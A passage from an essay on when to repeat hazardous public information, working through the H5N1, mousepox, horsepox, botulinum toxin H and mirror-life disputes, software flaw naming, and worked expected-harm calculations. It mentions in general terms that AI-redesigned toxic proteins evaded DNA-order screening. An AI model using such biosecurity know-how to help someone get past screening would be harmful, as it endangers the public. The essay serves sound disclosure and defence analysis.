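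In *Science versus Spin* (2012), risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman argues that Fouchier exaggerated his work while he wanted attention and played it down once the attention threatened publication. Sandman admits that he is inferring the motive, and there is no recording of the Malta talk. His case is strong on how easily the virus spread, because three journalists independently reported much the same claim. It is weaker on deaths, because only one of the three reported from Malta that airborne infection had killed ferrets, and Fouchier later insisted he had said they only got sick.

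But Michael Imperiale, a member of the government board that read the original paper, said the paper had also led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal. Whoever introduced the mistake, Fouchier and his institution were best placed to correct it, and Sandman found no sign that they had corrected the press reports in the months before February.

### How much of the alarm came from the description

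The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on dual-use research, which is research whose results could be used for both good and harm. In December 2011 it recommended that journals publish Fouchier's paper, and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, without details that would let others repeat the work.

Kawaoka's paper helps to separate the effect of the experiment from the effect of the publicity. He did not discuss his research publicly until January 2012, and his virus had not killed any ferrets, but the board still wanted his details left out. After Fouchier's presentation in Washington, *Science* contacted seven board members, and all of them said that at first sight the new information did not change their views. They were worried that scientists had made the virus spread between mammals at all, a claim Fouchier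 never withdrew. The comparison isn't perfect, because the board considered the papers together and might have been less worried about Kawaoka's on its own.

The board did change its advice on March 30. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. One was that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the clarification evidently mattered to some members. The majority also thought the results could help officials monitor bird flu, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's virus still appeared as dangerous as natural H5N1, and that the benefits for monitoring would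 not come soon.

CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, explained the reversal differently, accusing government officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to bring it about. Because the meeting also involved new data, a classified briefing and possible official pressure, nobody can say how many votes the clarification changed.

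The description probably explains much of the public alarm, because a virus that spread like seasonal flu and killed every ferret was far more frightening than the one in Fouchier's data. It explains much less of the specialists' alarm. There is no evidence that the dramatic language led anyone to misuse the research. The clearest harm was that people spent months debating a virus with properties the real one did not have. The exaggeration is therefore partly a case of false information rather than an information hazard. It could still have encouraged an attacker, because a leading virologist had publicly ranked this virus among the most dangerous that anyone could make.

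Fouchier had a legitimate reason to warn governments and scientists that H5N1 could become airborne, but he could have done so without a superlative. He wanted them to develop better vaccines and try to eradicate the virus in birds. The board agreed that the finding was important, because until then nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals.

### Names for software flaws

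Software engineers have a similar argument about naming security flaws. Most flaws have only a catalogue number, but in April 2014 researchers named a very serious one Heartbleed, and others soon began giving their own discoveries catchy names and logos, including some minor flaws. As an April Fool's joke in 2015, an executive at the security company Trend Micro offered two hours of graphic design to anyone whose bug needed a logo.

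Critics complain that a memorable name makes people rush to fix a flaw whether or not it is serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can install only one urgent patch today. An unnamed flaw has a 5% chance of causing a $1 million loss before tomorrow, and a famous one has a 0.5% chance of causing the same loss. If the manager patches the famous flaw, the expected loss is $45,000 higher than if they had patched the unnamed one. Red Hat, a software company that has to respond to such announcements, also worries that people will grow so tired of silly names that they ignore critical problems.

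In 2020, the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps manage reports of software flaws, tried giving each flaw a random-sounding name, such as Arbitrary Albatross, instead of a sensational one. Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* describes the program, called Vulnonym. Leigh Metcalf, a researcher at the center, thought people needed names because they remember words better than numbers, but objected that discoverers often use sensational names to get more attention for their work.

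The program used a mathematical rule called the Cantor depairing function, which turns every whole number into a different pair of whole numbers. One number in the pair can select an adjective from a list and the other a noun. The flaw's severity doesn't affect the choice of words, so any exaggeration in the name is accidental.

Vulnonym, a program for giving security flaws neutral names, could still produce sensational ones by accident. Ctrl.blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* complained about its sensational and suggestive names, and one news headline made fun of "Suggestive Bunny". The scheme's aims were also modest. In Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020), the center's researchers say they expected discoverers to keep naming flaws, and that the neutral names were only a test of whether names are more memorable than numbers.

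Neither side has good evidence about how much names distort priorities. Even if companies patch named flaws sooner, the names may not be the reason, because researchers are more likely to name flaws in popular products, which companies would hurry to patch anyway. A fair test would compare named and unnamed flaws of equal severity in equally popular software. A name that did speed up a repair could still do harm if it took time away from fixing a more serious flaw.

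### Alerting defenders without encouraging attackers

One objection to dull wording is that it fails to alert defenders as well as attackers. Miessler (2016), in *The Real Problem With Naming Vulnerabilities*, says that a flaw with a name, a website and a logo gets management's attention and becomes a priority. He finds it troubling that people need marketing to do something obviously necessary, but evidently some do. Heartbleed was serious enough to deserve the publicity. Disclosure deadlines also depend on attention, because they put pressure on vendors only if somebody notices when one is missed.

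The objection is strongest when defenders are numerous and hard to reach. Flu specialists would have read Fouchier's paper whatever he called the virus, but a shopkeeper who has never heard of a software flaw may need a frightening headline. Still, defenders and attackers need different information. Defenders need to know whether the danger applies to them, how urgent it is and what to do about it. A warning such as "Install this update today" conveys urgency without making the attack sound impressive or easy.

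Writers can most easily give up sympathetic or glamorous portrayals of people who did harm, because admiring an attacker doesn't help anyone defend against one. They can still write about people who die by suicide with compassion, without presenting the death as noble or as a solution to a problem.

The general public loses almost nothing when a writer leaves out a step-by-step account. Specialists sometimes need one to test a fix or check a result, and the writer can often send it to them directly. This is harder when the specialists are scattered among millions of software users, or when there is no system for sharing the details securely, as in the H5N1 dispute.

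Claims about how easy or powerful an attack is are harder to remove completely, because defenders use them to set priorities. A software manager should know whether exploiting a flaw takes an hour or a year. But boasts such as "a child could do it" and "one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" are poor substitutes for a severity rating or a measured result, and they are often wrong.

Losing vividness probably weakens a warning more than losing any other feature, since people remember and act on vivid warnings. Writers can often keep a warning vivid but change which parts they describe vividly. A report on a software flaw can vividly describe how a hospital had to cancel operations and how its staff recovered, while describing the break-in itself dryly. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the hospital's story could still attract someone who wants to cause that kind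 of damage.

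## Disputed publications in biology

Fouchier's H5N1 paper reported a new result, but biologists have also fought over papers whose defenders said they revealed almost nothing. In such a dispute, it helps to imagine the same content appearing without publicity, and the same publicity without the content. Attention was mostly responsible for the paper's effects if the content alone would have changed little, and the content was mostly responsible if the publicity alone would have changed little.

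### The mousepox virus

In early 2001 the Australian scientists Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw reported that a mousepox virus they had genetically altered killed even vaccinated mice. They had been looking for a way to control mouse populations. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people asked whether a similar change would make the smallpox vaccine ineffective.

Jackson thought the paper added little. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, he pointed to four earlier papers that described similar work on a related virus. Two other scientists at the same institution, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, agreed that the result was predictable, but argued that Jackson and Ramshaw should therefore never have done the experiment.

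But the people best placed to predict the result had thought it unlikely. In their proposal, the researchers mentioned that the altered virus might kill the mice, but they played down the possibility because mice of that kind had resisted mousepox before. Two review committees approved the work without raising any concern beyond routine containment. A result is much easier to call obvious after it has been published. The paper gave specialists proof of something that had seemed only remotely possible, and such confirmation matters most to someone who is still in doubt.

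Before publishing, the researchers consulted two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The Australian government had no objection either. Lewis and colleagues report that it agreed largely because another laboratory might make the same change without realising how dangerous the virus could become. The writer Richard Preston and others thought that information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger people.

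Most people heard about the experiment from the press. Ramshaw mentioned it to *New Scientist* during an interview about something else, and the magazine timed an article to coincide with the paper. Jackson told the Federation of American Scientists that the article sensationalised the work and its link to weapons. The magazine was not solely to blame, because the scientists' own press release, described in East Bay Express' *Publish and Perish?*, warned of the implications for biological warfare and called for stronger treaties. A spokesman for Porton Down, the British biodefence laboratory, said scientists needed to understand what their discoveries could do, but that telling them risked "bringing possibilities to the attention of the unscrupulous".

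In 2003 the virologist Mark Buller of Saint Louis University presented a follow-up experiment on vaccinated mice, which he said was meant to help American biodefence. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Creation of a Deadly Virus Sets Off Furor*) that he had received hate mail for it. Some experts credit the original paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. A vague warning would hardly have justified that effort, so the paper's content mattered more than its publicity to researchers working on defences, while the publicity mattered more to the general public.

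No one is known to have used the mousepox work to make a weapon, but this is weak evidence that publishing it was safe, because hardly anyone who read about it could have applied it to smallpox. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus.

### The horsepox synthesis

The horsepox dispute was about whether that barrier would last. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues made horsepox, another relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine from the virus, partly funded the work. *PLOS ONE* published the paper on January 19, 2018.

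Evans argued that the information was already public. "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field," he said in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, adding that many other scientists could have done the same work and didn't need a blueprint. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization (WHO) on smallpox research, disagreed. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, quotes him as saying that the paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do" and that nobody had done before.

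Both men may be right, because "the field" can mean different groups. Other poxvirus specialists may have learned nothing from the paper. But if an expert in building DNA learned from it, many other skilled people outside that small community could too, and any added harm depends on them. Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also objected to putting the complete account in a single paper, even if it was no great technical advance. Evans's reply about what specialists already knew doesn't address this objection to compiling the information.

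Evans's position is also hard to reconcile with the warning at the end of his paper that current technology put such viruses within reach, with "important implications for public health and biosecurity". If governments needed that warning, they had not properly understood the risk, which is compatible with his defence only if potential attackers were better informed than governments were. Inglesby rejected doing such an experiment to prove that it is possible, since the same reasoning would justify creating almost any new danger to show that it exists.

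The order of events makes it easier here than in the other cases to separate the effects of attention from those of content. Kupferschmidt (2018), in *Critics see only risks, no benefits in horsepox paper*, writes that the alarm began in July 2017, when *Science* first reported the work. For the next six months, anyone who followed the news could learn that the synthesis had succeeded, but the full methods were not yet public. Most of the harm from showing that it was possible, if there was any, had therefore been done before *PLOS ONE* made its decision, and the journal could still control only the release of the instructions.

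Several scientists and public-health experts wrote to the publisher asking it not to publish the paper. A spokesperson told Science that the journal's committee on dual-use research had agreed unanimously that the benefits, including possible improvements to vaccines, outweighed the risks. Inglesby complained that the committee never published its deliberations. Evans sat on WHO's smallpox advisory committee, but that committee learned of the project only after he had finished it.

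The claimed benefits look weak. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) found little scientific support for the proposed vaccine and an even weaker business case. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later said it would have shared its own horsepox strain, which would have made the synthesis unnecessary. Esvelt suggested that the team could have reported how well the vaccine worked without mentioning where the virus came from. If the benefits of publication were this small, even a slight added harm would outweigh them.

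Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the person least worried about a release decides for everybody. The dispute kept the horsepox paper in view. In October 2018, *PLOS Pathogens* published four opinion articles by people on both sides, which its editor introduced as a forum for "healthy and balanced discussion". One was by Esvelt, who cited the horsepox paper despite his caution about citations. By then the paper was so well known that leaving it out would have achieved little.

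### Botulinum toxin H

In the horsepox case, critics wanted the journal to withhold the methods. Five years earlier, another journal had withheld information about a newly reported toxin, with discouraging results. In October 2013, Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health and his colleagues announced the first new type of botulinum toxin in about 40 years, found in a sample from a sick baby. Antitoxins existed for all seven known types, but the team reported that none of them worked on the new one, which they called type H.

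The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to deposit gene sequences in a public database. It made an exception for a new botulinum toxin so that nobody could use the sequence to make the toxin before doctors had a treatment. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* quotes an editorial by David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, who wrote that the authors believed the sequence posed "an immediate and unusually serious risk to society". He thought withholding it had merit but would gain only a little time, and that the practice would damage research if scientists used it casually.

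According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), one reviewer of the paper agreed that releasing the sequence at once was too risky, but thought the paper had little value to medicine or biodefence without it. The reviewer suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. That would have avoided advertising the toxin as untreatable before most scientists had the information they needed to check the claim.

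Arnon's refusal to share the bacterial strain was a bigger obstacle to finding a treatment than the redaction, which is often blamed for the delay. The CDC asked for the strain in 2011 and did not get it until January 2014. In May 2012, officials from several agencies met Arnon and asked for it so that they could test the antitoxin in the national stockpile. An official at the National Institutes of Health later wrote to Arnon, saying he had run out of ways to engage constructively on the subject.

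Outside researchers had neither the strain nor the sequence. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients. He said that when he asked for it, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would let anyone make a dangerous weapon. He also suspected, correctly, that the toxin might be only a hybrid of known types.

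GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reports that, within a year of receiving the strain, the CDC found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the Californians had used an older, weaker antitoxin. If the CDC had received the strain when it first asked and had worked at the same speed, it could have settled the question before the papers came out.

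The California department defended its handling of the case by saying that it rarely dealt with discoveries of this kind and had proceeded carefully because there was "no immediate threat". This explanation is hard to reconcile with Relman's account of what the authors believed, unless the department only meant that nobody was using the toxin at the time. The department also had to withdraw its earlier claim that federal agencies had asked for the redaction.

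Paul Keim, a former chair of the government's biosecurity advisory board, praised the authors for recognising the danger and the journal for publishing a warning without the details, CIDRAP reports. But he thought the authors could have shared the sequence confidentially with qualified laboratories, with either a neutral third party to prevent scientific rivals from being shut out or a deadline for making it public.

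Nearly all the known harm came from how the information was released. The claim that the toxin was untreatable was false, though it could still have tempted an attacker. Lewis and colleagues point out that the worst plausible result was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and that an attacker would have needed considerable skill to turn a sequence into a weapon. They think wider disclosure, at least to some researchers, might have been safer. That seems right, although nobody could have been sure in 2013 that the toxin was treatable.

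### AI-designed proteins and controlled access

Imperiale and Relman (2017) complained in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* that the mousepox, milk-supply, bird-flu and toxin H papers had each received ad hoc treatment. The 1985 presidential directive still allowed only open publication or formal classification, and classification is poorly suited to university research. Yet in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel had suggested a middle course, with limited restrictions on a few findings, but only those that adversaries were thought not to have already. The panel's test therefore considered whether information was already public.

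In October 2025 *Science* tried a middle course of this kind with a paper by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and at organisations that make or screen DNA. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. Working only on computers, the team used AI to redesign known harmful proteins and found that the software missed many of the new versions. Before publishing, the team told the screening companies privately and helped them improve their software, much as in the coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

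Anyone can read the paper, but IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation based in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code and decides who may see them. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and the most hazardous files have the strictest conditions. The researchers wanted other scientists to be able to check and extend the work, which is impossible if a journal simply deletes the details. IBBIS's role is close to that of the neutral third party Keim had recommended.

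Much of the finding was already public. The AI design tools were freely available, and the team had described its process and main results in a preprint in December 2024. The *Science* paper gave a fuller account and drew far more publicity, some of which compared the weakness to a software zero-day. Controlled access can keep particular files from people who might misuse them, but it can't stop news coverage from spreading the fact that AI-designed proteins got past the checks.

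Michael Cohen, an AI-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told *MIT Technology Review* that the test looked too easy and that the improved software still failed too often. He thought the field would soon have to stop relying on DNA screening as its main defence. If he is right, the improvement gained less time than the 97% figure suggests. But his criticism of the defence doesn't show that releasing the files to everyone would have been better.

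### The warning about mirror life

The scientists who warned about mirror life in December 2024 did so to draw attention to it, whereas in the earlier cases publicity was at best a way to alert defenders and often an unwelcome side effect. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life shares one handedness for DNA and one for proteins, and mirror life would reverse both. Nobody can make it yet, but the scientists estimated that somebody could make mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise them.

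The basic danger of mirror life had been described in print for decades. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* that said mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" and that urged scientists to think about this before starting. *Wired* made a similar point in 2010. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, however, nobody had carried out a thorough risk assessment until building mirror life began to look possible. The published warnings were far from widely known, even among people who hoped to build mirror cells.

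The authors acknowledged that their technical report on mirror bacteria would draw attention to something destructive, but they gave two reasons for releasing it. First, well-meaning scientists were likely to create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. Second, anyone trying to make them within a decade would need a large team, a big budget and years of work. A warning would therefore be of little practical use to an attacker now, and it would make respectable funders and laboratories less likely to help one unknowingly. The authors wanted to discuss safeguards while these barriers were still high.

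A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a warning about mirror bacteria can do more good than harm even if it makes malicious use more likely. Suppose that without a warning there is a 10% chance that well-meaning scientists create mirror bacteria in the next 30 years and a 0.5% chance that somebody malicious does. If the warning cuts the first chance to 2%, it does more good than harm unless it raises the second above 8.5%, 17 times its original value. This assumes that the two outcomes are equally harmful and leaves out one benefit of restraint, which is that an attacker can't borrow techniques that legitimate scientists never develop.

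James Smith, who co-wrote the warning, told 80,000 Hours that everyone who had previously wanted to make mirror life was now calling for nobody to do so. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells. Zimmer (2024) reports that they stopped because of conversations among the scientists, before the warning was public. Private discussion had therefore already reached the people most likely to build a mirror cell, which supports Gregory Lewis's view that telling a few key people directly can achieve most of the benefit.

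Private discussion of mirror life would have worked less well over the next 30 years, because nobody knows who will be running the relevant laboratories and funding bodies by then. It would also have prevented other people from challenging the authors' judgement. One Stanford co-author argued in the university's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024) that bioengineers will routinely build entire cells and therefore have to discuss extreme cases such as mirror life.

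Publicity has also brought the idea to people who are not biologists. Smith said he was now most concerned about malicious actors, and noted that writers on AI had used mirror bacteria as an example, including in the *AI 2027* scenario. Someone who would never have read a 1992 letter to *Science* could easily come across the idea there. Smith has also described the danger vividly, saying that living with mirror bacteria could be like being able to catch Ebola from trees or a pet cat. This comparison makes the danger easy to grasp, but claiming that a weapon would be so powerful could also make it attractive.

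Not all scientists have accepted the position that nobody should create mirror bacteria given current knowledge. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting where more than 125 participants discussed how governance and public dialogue could develop alongside the science, "rather than debating whether such work should ever occur". NTI's *Risky Business* is firmer, proposing that funders restrict money for high-risk mirror biology and that international bodies write down a norm against creating mirror life.

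In July 2026, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford et al.) found that awareness was still limited outside specialist communities and that governments had not yet developed policies or a way of explaining the subject. It recommends that governments take the lead, use analogies carefully and prepare for misunderstandings. If awareness is as limited as the paper reports, publicity has so far brought less risk and less benefit than the debate over the warning assumed.

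### Attention, content or manner of release

The table gives a judgement about each case's effects on scientists, officials and the public, because there is no public record of an attacker using any of these papers.

| Case | Already public | What the publication added | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Similar work on a related virus | Evidence that a vaccine could fail in mice | Content for biodefence, attention for the public |
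| Horsepox | General methods that specialists knew | A full account of making a relative of smallpox | Attention in 2017; unclear for the 2018 paper |
| Toxin H | Seven known types and their antitoxins | A mistaken report that no antitoxin worked | Manner of release |
| AI-designed proteins | The tools and the main finding | Fuller results, with sensitive files restricted | Manner for the files, attention for the finding |
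| Mirror life | Scattered remarks about the danger | A thorough assessment by 38 scientists | Attention |

The judgement about toxin H is the most secure, because emails and dates show who was waiting for what. The judgement about mirror life is less secure. The 1992 letter contained the central idea and had little visible effect, which suggests that attention made the difference. But the 38 authors in 2024 also brought a detailed analysis and their reputations, and their warning might have failed if either had been missing.

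The horsepox paper is the hardest to judge. Separating the effect of its instructions from the effect of the news of the synthesis would require knowing whether anyone capable of using the paper was stuck on a step it explained. Endy's remark suggests that such people exist, but not that any of them wanted to make smallpox. A state weapons programme might have solved the same problems in secret, in which case the paper would not have helped it.

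The number of qualified researchers who apply to IBBIS for the restricted files could eventually provide better evidence of how much those files add to the public material. If hardly any apply, the open paper probably contained most of what they needed. The applications would provide much less evidence about attackers, because a careful attacker would be unlikely to fill in the form honestly.

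## Deciding whether and how to repeat public information

Editors and researchers usually have to decide whether to publish before anyone knows how attackers will react. They can still identify the factors the decision depends on and roughly estimate each one.

### Five questions

Scientists often post their papers on a website called arXiv, and most also upload the files used to produce them. Many don't realise that anyone can download these files, and some leave private comments, passwords or links to other documents in them. Three teams of researchers have searched the files for such leaks and reached different conclusions about whether to release their search tools.

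Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, argue that the public availability of such files is only the starting point for ethical reasoning. They advise researchers to draw as little extra attention as possible to exposed information. How researchers disclose a finding should depend on how harmful it is, how sure they are of it and whether anyone can act on it. Whether anyone can act matters here because arXiv gives authors almost no way to delete old files. An author who learns that a file contains a password can change the password, but one who left a rude remark about a colleague usually can't remove it, and a study that quotes the remark makes people more likely to read it.

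Anyone thinking of repeating a public fact can ask five questions:

1. Who will newly notice the fact, and how many of them would misuse it?
2. What could those people do with it, and how much damage would that cause?
3. How many defenders would learn of the danger, or finally act on it?
4. Does a fix exist, and can defenders apply it before attackers act?
5. Which form of release helps defenders most, compared with how much it helps attackers?

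The first four questions supply the factors of a product. As before, let $k$ be the number of people who would misuse the fact and have it in mind, $q$ the chance that each causes an incident if nothing protects the target, and $d$ the damage per incident. Let $u$ be the share of targets that are still unprotected. Expected harm is then $kqud$, and

$$\text{added harm} = d\,(k_1 q_1 u_1 - k_0 q_0 u_0),$$

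where 1 marks the values if someone repeats the fact and 0 the values if nobody does. The way to answer the fifth question is to repeat the calculation for each form of release. Other benefits of publishing, such as better science, have to be weighed separately.

### One fault, first obscure and then famous

Suppose a fault in one make of parking machine lets drivers park without paying. The machines are in 200 towns of similar size, where 20,000 drivers might use the trick if they had it in mind. Each of these drivers who has it in mind has a 50% chance of using it in the next year, which would cost the town $40. The maker offers a free update that fixes the fault, but each town has to install it.

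In the obscure version, the fault appears only in a maintenance manual that anyone can download, 200 of the drivers know about it, and no town has installed the update. In the famous version, the fault has been on the national news for months, 19,000 of the drivers know about it, and 40% of the towns have updated their machines. A newspaper is considering a story, and the table gives invented figures for four things the editor could do.

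| Version and choice | Drivers with the trick in mind | Towns unprotected | Expected loss | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure: say nothing | 200 | 100% | $4,000 | none |
| Obscure: write privately to the towns | 200 | 60% | $2,400 | −$1,600 |
| Obscure: public warning without the trick | 600 | 50% | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Obscure: full story | 10,000 | 50% | $100,000 | $96,000 |
| Famous: say nothing | 19,000 | 60% | $228,000 | none |
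| Famous: write privately to the towns | 19,000 | 58% | $220,400 | −$7,600 |
| Famous: public warning without the trick | 19,000 | 50% | $190,000 | −$38,000 |
| Famous: full story | 19,200 | 50% | $192,000 | −$36,000 |

Publishing the full story adds $96,000 of harm when the fault is obscure and prevents $36,000 of harm when it is famous. A private letter is the best choice for the obscure fault. It achieves little for the famous one, because the towns with that fault already know about it, and embarrassment would do more than information to get them to act.

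If the story doesn't change $q$, it breaks even when

$$\frac{u_1}{u_0} = \frac{k_0}{k_1}.$$

The story about the obscure fault multiplies the number of drivers who know of the fault by 50, so it does net harm unless the share of unprotected towns falls to 2% of what it was. Hardly any public warning works that well. The story about the famous fault raises the number of drivers who know by only about 1%, so it does no net harm if it persuades about 1% of the unprotected towns to protect themselves.

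Publishing the story about the famous fault would do more harm than good in either of two cases. If the maker had no update, every town would be unprotected with or without the story, so the story would add $4,000 of harm and prevent none. If the story made the trick sound so fun that $q$ rose from 50% to 65%, the expected loss would be $249,600, which is $21,600 more than if the newspaper had not run the story.

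An editor will rarely know these numbers to within a factor of two, but often doesn't need to. The most important is $k_0$, the number of people who already know the trick, which an editor can roughly estimate from news coverage, download counts and any sign that people are already using it.

### Three principles from biosecurity

Lewis and colleagues offer three principles for managing hazardous biological information. The first is to predict which work is likely to produce it, if possible before the work begins, while there is still time to plan. They suggest looking for the missing information that attackers would find hardest to obtain, and also for information that could substitute for something else attackers lack. They also want researchers to consider future hazards, since a result that is useless today may become dangerous when a technique gets cheaper.

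They add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it would have larger consequences than overestimating it. This is sensible if the worst outcome is a pandemic, but less convincing for their own example of botulinum toxin, where overestimating the hazard made it harder to assess.

Their second principle is to describe how, and how much, the information would help good and bad actors. For mousepox, the worst plausible outcome was the deliberate release of a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop, which could threaten civilisation. They therefore think the case for disclosure had to be stronger than it did for toxin H.

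Publicising even an easily rediscovered fact can be risky for the same reason. If five expert groups each have a 95% chance of finding the fact unaided, telling all five informs, on average, only 0.25 groups that would not have found it. But if there are also 10,000 amateurs who would misuse the fact, each with a 1% chance of finding it, a news story that reaches half of those who haven't found it informs almost 5,000 more people.

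How much harm publicity does depends on what amateurs can do. If an expert group that knows the fact has a one-in-ten chance of carrying out an attack and an amateur has a one-in-10,000 chance, publicity adds 0.025 expected attacks by experts and about 0.5 by amateurs. If the amateur's chance is one in a million, publicity adds only 0.005 expected attacks by amateurs, and experts account for most of the added attacks even though publicity hardly helps them.

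The third principle is to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages plausible bad actors. Sometimes no single way works best against all of them. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors in the bird-flu dispute. Publishing more would have helped anyone who wanted to misuse the virus, but publishing less would have kept knowledge from the people watching for a natural version.

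There are options between repeating public information freely and withholding it, such as checking who gets access, not pointing out a misuse that specialists could infer, and writing in technical language that outsiders find hard to follow. These strategies have drawbacks and may stop working as science becomes easier to access. Technical language is already a weak barrier, since a language model will explain most of it on request.

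### Guidance for newcomers

Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian wrote *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* for people new to biosecurity, and a May 2024 version was for a course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. They tell participants not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm, to use well-known historical examples and to consult others before acting alone. They warn against "amplifying the signal of public but relatively obscure information" but call it "generally pretty safe" to discuss what is already well known.

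This is close to the distinction between publicly available and widely known facts, and it leads to the same conclusions as the parking example. The guidance lists subjects that seem safe, including the mousepox and horsepox papers. It sometimes allows a general fact but not the details behind it. For instance, participants may say that some companies fail to screen DNA orders adequately, but Bakerlee and Alexanian would consider a list of those companies hazardous.

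Whether information is well known depends on the audience, however. A biosecurity reading group can discuss the horsepox paper without revealing much, because nearly everyone in the field has heard of it. Most newspaper readers haven't, and an editor who relied on this list would be applying it to an audience it wasn't written for.

Bakerlee and Alexanian use a hypothetical calculation to show why even a few years' delay can be valuable. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody publicizes it, people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in ten years, leaving 20 years of exposure. Publicizing it today would increase the exposure by 50%, to 30 years, which they conclude could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

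The answer is right only if the 5% is the absolute probability that this design leads to a catastrophe within 30 years. In that case, 50% more exposure raises the risk from 5% to 7.5%, or to 7.4% if one compounds the yearly risks instead of adding them. But they describe the 5% as a share of the total risk. If the total risk is 10%, this design contributes 0.5 percentage points, and the extra exposure raises that to 0.75. Publicity then adds 0.25 points, a tenth of the 2.5 points they give. That increase would still be serious, because the outcome is a global catastrophe.

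The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from the extra ten years. If an early warning let them halve the risk in every year, the risk over 30 years of exposure would be 3.75%, lower than the original 5%. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that biological weaknesses are often vastly harder to patch than software. They also think the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment, work against many threats, so people can build them without knowing about a particular one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the fourth question, whether a fix exists.

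Obvious ideas can take a long time to occur to anyone, which is one reply to the argument that somebody else will soon reveal the idea anyway. Charles Darwin, for example, thought of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did. But many discoveries occur to several people at once, as in the fission research of 1939. This history is a reason to ask how many people are working on the problem rather than assume a long delay.

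### RAND's two forms

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that RAND researchers developed for making such decisions at RAND's own biosecurity centre. The project leader submits a ten-question form, which takes less than half an hour to complete, with the research proposal. The leader completes a second form, with 16 questions, within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than its midpoint. This form takes about an hour. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication.

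The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify an existing hazard. Including amplification is useful because it means researchers who only review published work can't answer "no" on the grounds that everything in their report is public.

Answering "no" ends the first form, however, so a lot depends on whether scientists recognise a hazard. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, gives reason to doubt that they will, because most respondents considered the risks of releasing information less than once a year and had received no formal instruction on the subject. Managers at RAND review the forms and should catch some mistakes.

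For projects that continue, the team scores the likelihood of misuse from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain) and the consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The two scores place each project on a 25-square grid, called a risk matrix, which sorts projects into four groups.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research, with no special precautions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
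| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Atanda and colleagues admit that a risk matrix only approximates expected harm and is least reliable for small probabilities. Likelihoods of 0.01% and 1% can get the same score, even though the expected loss from a possible $10 billion disaster is $1 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. They recommend especially careful judgement for unlikely but severe events, perhaps including a direct calculation of expected harm.

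The suggested action for intermediate risks, leaving out methods and data, also doesn't suit every hazard the first question can identify. It reduces the risk from details but does very little about the risk from drawing attention. The researchers call their list of actions a starting point, so an institution could add others, such as publishing without a press release.

### When any one person can publish

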